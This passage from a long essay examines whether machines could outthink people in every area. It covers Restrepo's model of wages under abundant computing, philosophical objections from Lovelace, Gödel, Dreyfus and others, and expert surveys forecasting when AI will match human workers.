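where L is the work people do, Q is the computing power used for that work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. In the example above, α for a check is one-fiftieth of a machine-hour.

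Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power increases, computers take over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reports that he suggests much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power would do more good elsewhere, for example in reducing risks to human survival. People could therefore have jobs even if machines outthink them at everything, so high employment would not be evidence against the superiority claim.

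In the model, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace their work, while labour's share of total income approaches zero. Labour's share can fall without anybody taking a pay cut. Suppose wages and computing each bring in $100 billion a year. If computing later brings in $9,900 billion and wages stay the same, labour's share falls from 50% to 1%. If everyone then stopped working, output would fall by only 1%.

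In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin connect the model with the argument that even an AI as far above people as people are above ants could gain from trading with people, because its time would still have other uses. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) welcome Restrepo's economic definition of general intelligence and note that his predictions concern a world with abundant computing power.

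In the model on Restrepo's slides, people and computing power are the only inputs. With competitive markets, this implies that average wages cannot fall below what they would be without AI. Suppose 100 people can together produce goods worth $20,000 a day without AI. If AI companies offered them less than that in total, they could do better by ignoring the companies and trading with one another. Individuals could still lose, for instance if a machine replaced the only skill they had, but other workers would gain at least as much.

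The same reasoning makes the 4-cent wage look less bad. A proof costs 2 cents to produce, so the pay for an hour of checking buys two proofs, one more than the person could have written in that time. If food and housing became as cheap as proofs, 4 cents an hour might be enough to live on.

But food and housing need land and energy, which data centres also use. If a data centre can pay ten times as much for a field as a farmer can, people may lose the means to produce food for one another, and the guarantee fails. Wages could then fall below what people need to survive, and they would have to own some of the land or computing power or receive income from those who do.

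A model more favourable to workers drops Restrepo's assumption that computers can do all valuable work. If people always spend a tenth of their income on things that only a person can provide, labour's share of income cannot fall below 10%, however much computing power grows. If total income rises a hundredfold, wages from this work rise a hundredfold too. Computing power cannot replace a performer for someone who wants a human one, so the cost of computing no longer limits the performer's pay.

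The two models therefore differ mainly in whether some work will always require a person. The favourable model also assumes that demand for that work keeps pace with income. If most income went to a few owners of computing power who spent only a thousandth of it on services provided by people, labour's share of income from those services would be 0.1%.

### Thinking or standing

Work that requires a person could remain even if machines were better at every kind of thinking. If a machine produced exactly the same result and something valuable were still missing, people's advantage in that work would be one of standing, meaning that it depends on who does the work. Only an advantage in thinking would count against the claim that machines outthink people in every area.

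The appeal of professional chess clearly depends on who is playing. Ordinary computers play better than Magnus Carlsen, but spectators still watch him because they want to see a contest between people. A visit from a friend when you are in hospital is similar, since a machine that said the same words would still not be the friend. Mathematics is partly like this too, if its aim is for people to understand it, because a machine cannot understand it for them.

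Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, and that it then makes sense to ask only whether AI helps the person. Requiring a doctor to approve a program's diagnosis, for example, may serve two purposes. One is for the doctor's judgment to catch mistakes, and experiments can test whether it does. The other is to give a harmed patient someone to hold responsible, which would matter even if the doctor never caught an error.

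The two reasons can conflict. If a program diagnoses better than doctors and they overrule it when it is right, the rule that gives patients someone to blame also makes their diagnoses worse. A legislature could instead make the company that sells the program liable. The doctor's role would then depend on whether the doctor improves the diagnosis.

Choosing goals also involves both. King says people are good at picking important research questions, and if he is right, that is an advantage in thinking. Researchers could test this by asking mathematicians and machines to choose 50 open problems each, then checking ten years later which choices had led to more useful work.

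People still need to decide what they want, even when a machine could predict their choice. A patient may have to choose between a treatment that offers a longer life with constant nausea and one that offers a shorter life without it. A program might predict the patient's choice better than the family could, but the hospital would still need the patient's consent, because the right to choose belongs to the patient even if the patient reasons badly.

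But such a right is worth less to people who cannot judge their options. If a hospital's ethics board cannot follow a machine's reasoning and so approves every plan it produces, the board still has the authority to refuse, but the machine's output determines what happens to patients.

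## Arguments about the limits of machine thought

Tests show how particular machines perform on particular tasks. Some writers instead argue from general principles that human thinking cannot keep any advantage over machines, while others argue that it must always keep one.

### The case that no human advantage will last

The case against a lasting human advantage rests on three premises.

1. Thinking is a physical process, and a machine could reproduce it.
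2. Human ability is not the most that such a process can achieve.
3. Digital minds gain from speed, from copying and from shared learning.

If all three are true, machines could come to think better than people in every area.

The British statistician Good (1965) made an early argument about the limits of machine thought in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

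Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine already includes superiority in every area, so his argument describes what would follow from such a machine and does not show that anyone can build one. The intelligence explosion also depends on how much each machine improves on the last. For example, the first machine might design a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale, with each later step gaining half as much as the one before. The gains would be 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total would never exceed 20. If the gains stay level or grow, the total has no limit. The argument was also a poor guide to timing, since Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably appear in the twentieth century.

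The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the advantages of digital minds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage, including its figures.

| | Brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one component | At most about 200 signals a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals between components | At most 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second, using light |
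| Number of components | Just under 100 billion neurons | Can fill a warehouse or more |
| Working memory | Four or five items | Much larger |
| Long-term memory | About a billion bits, on one estimate | About a hundred times more in a cheap smartphone |

On these figures, a processor's components are ten million times faster than neurons, but that does not mean a computer thinks ten million times faster, because it may need many operations to do the work of one neuron. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* allows for a thousand, which would reduce Bostrom's ratio to 10,000. Existing systems are nowhere near that fast. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes for an average task on a test of office work. At 10,000 times human speed, that would equal nine months of nonstop human work, far longer than a person needs for an office task such as editing a spreadsheet.

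The ability to copy a digital model may matter more than its speed. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Hinton (2023) points out that a brain's knowledge depends on its particular cells and dies with them. People can pass it on only by teaching, which is slow. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a digital model, have each learn from different data, and average the changes to their parameters. Suppose three copies start with a parameter of 0.50, and training on separate data would change it by +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03. The average change is +0.02, so all three copies move to 0.52, and each has learned from data that only the others processed.

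This kind of sharing happens during training, and copies often share much less when they are put to work. For example, the 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged written messages, as people do. Identical copies also have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may all miss the same error.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports Hinton's argument for how a model that learns from human writing could exceed the people who wrote it. If the model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, the contradiction can serve as a training signal without any new data. But a contradiction does not show which belief is wrong. Suppose a model believes that all swans are white, that a certain bird is a swan and that the bird is black. It has to give up one of these beliefs, and more reasoning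 may not be enough to choose which one without someone looking at the bird. Hinton's method should therefore work best in mathematics, where a program can often check the answer.

Chess engines already outplay the best human players, so human ability is not always the limit. In noughts and crosses, no machine can beat a careful child, who can force a draw against any opponent. Whether machines can surpass people matters only in areas where people leave room for improvement, which probably include nearly all the important ones.

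### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, described the Analytical Engine in the 1840s, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

A century later, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) agreed with Lovelace about the evidence available to her but noted that the Engine was a universal computer. With enough memory and speed, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that originated things.

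Turing also considered a version of the objection, that machines can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, because people who know a fact do not immediately know everything that follows from it. The Robbins proof is a good example, since its conclusion followed from equations that mathematicians had known for decades.

Surprise alone is a low standard for originality, since dice can surprise us too. Turing wrote a small program that returned one sixteen-digit number when given another. He defied anyone to predict its outputs from earlier ones, but nobody would call those outputs original.

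Turing's discussion of learning machines gives a better answer to Lovelace's objection. He observed that the teacher of such a machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it. AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules of chess and a way to learn from games, but not the plans that grandmasters later studied. Lovelace would still be right that people wrote the instructions, but those instructions specified how to learn and left open what the program would find.

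Turing compared the machine Lovelace described to a piano string, which sounds when a hammer strikes it and then falls silent. He asked whether a machine could instead resemble a nuclear reactor above its critical size, so that one idea led to more than one further idea. The yeast system at Chalmers moved slightly towards this when it derived a new hypothesis from a failed one. A machine that met Turing's description would keep producing worthwhile questions after people stopped supplying them.

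Some critics object that machines have no experiences, whatever they produce. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Lichtenberg quotes, calls language models "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings. Even if he is right, a lack of experience in machines does not guarantee people any advantage in thinking, since a chess engine can win without enjoying the game.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

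Another argument is an attempt to prove mathematically that minds exceed machines. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic. A formal system is a list of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every proof, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For a system F that includes basic arithmetic, his reasoning goes roughly like this.

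1. Every statement and every proof in F is a string of symbols, so we can give each one a number.
2. The claim that one string is a proof of another then becomes a claim about numbers, which F can express.
3. Using this code, Gödel constructed a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of G.
4. If F had a proof of G, then G would be false. But F could also verify that the proof exists, which amounts to proving the opposite of G, so F would be inconsistent.
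5. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books starting in 1989. They suppose that F can prove exactly what a human mathematician can. The mathematician follows the five steps and concludes that G is true. F cannot prove G, so the mathematician can do something F cannot. Since F could stand for any machine, they conclude that no machine matches the human mind.

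The problem is that step 5 proves only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, which F cannot prove, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If F does describe our reasoning, then we cannot prove that our reasoning is consistent either. Lucas and Penrose need us to know that F is consistent, but they cannot assume we know this without assuming that F does not describe our reasoning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made essentially this reply in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument.

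Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for arithmetic from axioms he thought were laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction.

Lucas answered that people must be consistent, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, and people do not believe everything. But people often hold two incompatible beliefs without drawing every conclusion from them. A programmer could similarly limit the conclusions a machine draws from a contradiction.

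Turing had already discussed the argument in 1950, using his own theorem that there are questions a given computer cannot answer correctly. He noted that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. A person who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has not shown that they can outdo all machines. If a programmer adds the statement G to the system F as a new axiom, the larger system proves G at once, but there is then another statement it cannot prove.

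A language model also doesn't have to restrict itself to what it can prove. Like a person, it can write out the five steps and assert G, at the risk of being wrong.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, perhaps connected with quantum gravity. If he is right, a computer could not reproduce thinking even though thinking is physical. No experiment has yet found such a process in the brain.

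### Skills that nobody can write down

Early AI researchers often tried to write down human expertise as rules. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that this would fail because experts mostly respond to a whole situation without consulting rules. Rules also need interpreting, and if interpreting them takes further rules, the process never ends.

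The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a related point about what he called tacit knowledge, remarking that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist stays upright by steering into a fall. For a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve must vary inversely with the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner to ride.

Turing agreed that no list of rules could cover every case. A driver may know to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but have no rule for when both come on together. Turing denied that this made people different from machines. A rule of conduct is something a person can consciously follow, whereas a law of behaviour describes what a body does, such as crying out when pinched. People could lack complete rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour.

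Learning from examples greatly weakens Dreyfus's objection. A neural network can learn to recognise faces from thousands of photographs, without anyone writing down how to do it. The network's skill is also tacit, in that its developers can rarely state it as rules. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid the problem of writing rules. He still doubted that they would generalise as people do, because people's bodies and needs determine which similarities matter to them.

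A machine that learns from examples can't learn what the examples leave out. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse, but record only the temperature and pulse. A model trained on those records cannot learn from the signs that nobody wrote down. People have an advantage as long as this evidence is missing. The advantage need not be permanent, because cameras and sensors could record more of the evidence, and a robot can collect its own by practising.

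### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a broader argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no amount of data would be enough. They argue that human intelligence arises from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially. They conclude that computers, which run mathematical models, cannot reproduce everything such a system does.

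Their main reason is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble in which each round multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. If four people each start with $100 and each gets a different one of the four possible two-round sequences, they end with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, although three of the four have lost money. Over many rounds, the average grows by 5% a round, while almost every individual loses about 5% a round.

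Machine learning assumes that the situations a model is used in come from the same distribution as its training examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life keeps producing situations outside that distribution, so a low error rate in training does not guarantee that the model will perform well later.

A machine that learns from the past has no guarantee of success in new situations, but it may still succeed. People also learn from the past and have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. Yet they also regard the brain as entirely physical. Evolution produced it without any mathematical model of the world. They would have to show why engineers could not produce the same ability by training and selection.

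Landgrebe and Smith also consider an argument from physics. In 1985 the Oxford physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If so, it could simulate the brain, which is such a system. Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process, so it could not predict what happens in an open environment.

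The objection about measurement is sound, since nobody is likely to copy a brain particle by particle, but a machine can think well without being a copy of anyone. Turing discussed an analogue machine whose exact answers a digital computer could not predict. Asked for the value of π, the digital computer could still give the right sort of answer by choosing 3.14 a little over half the time and nearby values otherwise. The objection that a machine follows only one path also applies to people.

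Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. Astra's results on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 count against this prediction, but only partly, because OpenAI could have trained the model on similar games. New proofs are weaker evidence against it, since Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematics can capture systems with explicit rules. A better test would be a long negotiation or a year of running a school, where the people involved change their aims as they go.

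### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have formally proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. That is, the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

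Their proof imagines an engineer who can sample as many examples of human behaviour as they like. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε.

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and ε is a small margin. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies would be human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program needs to succeed only slightly more often.

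The proof connects this task with a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, you receive examples labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A fast method for the engineer's task would also solve this problem, because you could give it the examples and check whether the program it produces beats chance. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore argue that no such method exists.

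Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in this step. The engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes one that works on almost any distribution of examples a computer can generate. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on the artificial examples in the proof.

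The same reasoning would prove that computers cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones, an easy task. Guerzhoy observes that a class of problems can be intractable as a whole even if some of its members are simple. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the result therefore limits learning across all problems but does not show that the problems people care about are hard.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms with outputs that look random, such as encrypting a message with a secret key, but neither a machine learner nor another person could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human-level cognition.

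Even a repaired proof might not establish human superiority, because a machine can outthink people without thinking like them. Chess engines win while playing many moves that no person would choose.

### Universal explainers

Deutsch takes an unusual position between the two sides. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. In his view, a machine could match people but exceed them only in speed and memory, which people can also increase by using computers.

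The idea extends the result that any universal computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that, similarly, a mind that can create explanations at all has no fixed limit on what it can explain.

Unlike the claim about computers, which is a theorem, the claim about explanation is a conjecture. Given millions of years, a person could work through a language model's calculations with pencil and paper and reach its answer without understanding it. Being able to carry out any computation is therefore not enough for understanding. Deutsch's best evidence is that people have kept finding explanations for things that once seemed beyond them, such as the chemistry of stars. This record of success supports his view, but it cannot include an explanation that nobody will ever grasp.

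Even if Deutsch is right, a large enough gap in speed and memory would remove the advantage in practice. Suppose understanding some theory required reading a million pages. A person who read 20 pages a day would need about 137 years, so no one would ever understand the theory, even though it would be within human reach in Deutsch's sense. A group could divide up the pages, but then each member would understand only a part.

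Memory causes a similar problem. People can keep track of more than four or five items on paper, but they then have to look back and forth and may miss a connection between distant pages. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building a different kind of mind. There may be no limit to what people can do indirectly, because they can build machines, but those machines could still be better at the thinking.

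Thinking faster helps less when other steps take most of the time. If an experiment needs one day of planning and nine days for yeast to grow, planning a thousand times faster shortens the project from ten days to slightly over nine. People also have to wait for the yeast, so the delay reduces the machine's lead but doesn't put people ahead.

More speed would not correct poor judgement. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues dropped ideas after small tests even though they had money left for larger ones. If the agents lacked the ability to create good explanations, Deutsch's claim that minds differ only in speed and memory would not apply to them.

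### Possible machines and existing machines

The claim that a future machine could outthink people in every area differs from the claim that existing machines already do. Today's failures cannot refute the first claim, since a later machine may succeed. Even Landgrebe and Smith, who are confident that general machine intelligence is impossible, concede that flawed benchmarks do not prove this. Bostrom's figures for neurons and processors do not depend on how well any AI program works, so they cannot show that GPT-6 Astra chooses research questions better than a mathematician.

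Turing hoped machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", but admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He thought the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the twentieth century and running the test.

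## What experts expect

Researchers survey experts about when they expect machines to match or surpass people. The answers show which dates informed people find plausible, how much they disagree and whether their views are changing. But these surveys can't settle whether machines already outthink people, because the respondents rely on the same incomplete tests as everyone else. An expert on language models may also know little about how a nurse or a negotiator thinks.

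### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, which covered "high-level machine intelligence". This exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

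High-level machine intelligence is close to the claim that machines outthink people in every area, but it is harder to reach because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. Someone could expect machines to think better than people about everything by 2030 and still expect this milestone decades later, because a robot that can wire a house might cost more than an electrician. The milestone may be easier in another way, since a machine could outperform ordinary workers without matching the best ones.

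Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. News reports usually quote the year in which the average reaches 50%, which is not the same as the typical respondent's date. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even.

| Fieldwork | Researchers | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
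|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last of these surveys in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, compared with 15% in the previous survey. Respondents to the new survey answered before AlphaEvolve, GPT-5 or the Navier–Stokes proof existed, so the 2042 estimate does not reflect what AI researchers expected in autumn 2026.

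A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had this problem. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of its 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and that this group was the most eager to take part. Only 29 respondents were among the 100 most cited AI authors. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives the survey's median date as 2040 and reports that the groups interested in general intelligence gave the earliest dates. The survey's milestone was also easier, since the questionnaire in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) asked about machines that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical person.

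AI Impacts tries to avoid this bias by writing to every author it can find, paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. Its *FAQ* adds that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply in 2023. Those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a balanced sample might have given a slightly earlier date. The survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts finds people.

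### How the wording changes the date

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. This makes little sense if respondents took the two questions literally. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do the surgeon's job. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups probably held similar views. At least one date must therefore be a poor measure of what respondents believed, and nobody knows which.

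Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have answered when machines would replace workers, although the question asked when they could.

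A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. The researchers asked half the respondents in which year the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely the milestone was within a given number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents given the first version put the 50% point 17 years away, while those given the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts gives both versions equal weight, so its published date falls between the two.

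Most respondents therefore probably had no firm date in mind and worked one out when they read the question. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative than any single date, and both dates have moved earlier since 2022, but even these changes are hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for machines to do every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The launch of ChatGPT between the surveys may have changed researchers' general outlook more than their views on particular problems.

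AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reducing the results to a single year. Its reanalysis of the 2023 data, which combines tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance that machines could do everything by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the results of a survey from 20 April to 11 May.

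The panel considered an AI system on public sale that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, compared with how well people did them in 2025. Running it could cost up to five times as much as paying a person.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

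The date of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing this century, which has an 80% chance. The overall chance is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% somewhere between those years. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers.

The conditional date is one of several reasons why the results cannot be set directly beside those from AI Impacts.

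| | AI Impacts | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | December 2024 | April–May 2026 |
| Work included | All tasks, including physical ones | Non-physical tasks |
| Standard | Better than human workers at every task | Better than nine in ten professionals at 90% of tasks |
| Cost | Less than a person | Up to five times as much as a person |
| What has to happen | Machines could do the work | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system can |
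| Main date | 2042, if science continues undisrupted | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel's milestone is easier in some ways, since the machine needs no body and may cost more than a person. But a machine that outperforms ordinary workers could still fall short of the top tenth of lawyers. The experts also had to predict each other's opinions, which may change more slowly than the machines do. The Forecasting Research Institute had previously revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how it presented another question about what panellists would later think.

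Even if the panel agreed that such a system existed, people might still outthink machines in some areas. In a job with 20 equally common tasks, for example, people could do better at two, and the best tenth of professionals could do better at more.

Experts' views also vary widely around the median. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. They also found that most forecasts fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies. The AI Futures Project predicts one of the earliest dates. Its November 2026 update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

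### How past forecasts turned out

Some early experts expected machines to match or outthink people far too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century also failed. Other experts were more cautious. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports that most of them thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. Their caution was reasonable, since people still disagreed in 2026 about whether it had arrived.

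Recent forecasts about particular tests have often underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The 2026 panel also predicted METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

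Forecasts about mathematics were even less accurate. In 2023, AI researchers expected machines to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. They expected machines to be able to wire a new house sooner, in 17 years. Within three years, OpenAI's agents had produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and GPT-6 Astra had solved Erdős problems important enough for a leading journal. Even if OpenAI's staff steered the agents, that would hardly explain an error of more than 20 years.

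An early success doesn't always show that a forecast was wrong. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Success in 2026 is consistent with that forecast. A forecast of 2.3% is harder to defend, but unlikely things do happen, and people tend to quote the forecasts that were furthest off.

Experts can be too cautious about single tests and still expect machine supremacy too early, because supremacy requires machines to lead in every area. Suppose there are 20 areas, and machines have a 90% chance of overtaking people in each by 2040. If the areas are independent, the chance that machines lead in all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In practice, progress in one area often helps in others, so the chance would probably be higher, but it could not exceed 90%. The date for "every task" depends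 on the hardest task, and experts may not know which task that is. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 for a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category of answers was computer and mathematical work.

### Polls from autumn 2026

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what mathematicians thought after the Navier–Stokes announcement. The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October and covered 268 researchers from nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. About 9% had become more likely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*.

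The researchers describe the survey as an informal check. They distributed it through colleagues and mailing lists, so the response rate is unknown. Nearly all the answers came before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.

The career question also does not show that these mathematicians think machines outperform them. One respondent worried that a university would rather spend $2,000 on AI for a professor than $40,000 a year on a junior researcher, which could happen even if the researcher did better work. Another thought the human role was shifting from solving problems to explaining the solutions. The declaration by Fields medallists is even less useful as a measure of opinion, because only people who agreed with it signed it.

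A voting site that theHigherGeometer (2026) described in November may provide more direct evidence. It lets mathematicians who have published in a journal within the past five years anonymously rate statements about AI. The publication requirement excludes many of the graduate students who answered the earlier survey, so the two groups may well answer differently.

Between 1 and 9 October, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought artificial general intelligence (a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks) already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

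Only 5.9% of the poll's respondents, about six people, thought superintelligence existed. The poll defined superintelligence as a system far better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields, so even those six may not think machines outthink people in every field.
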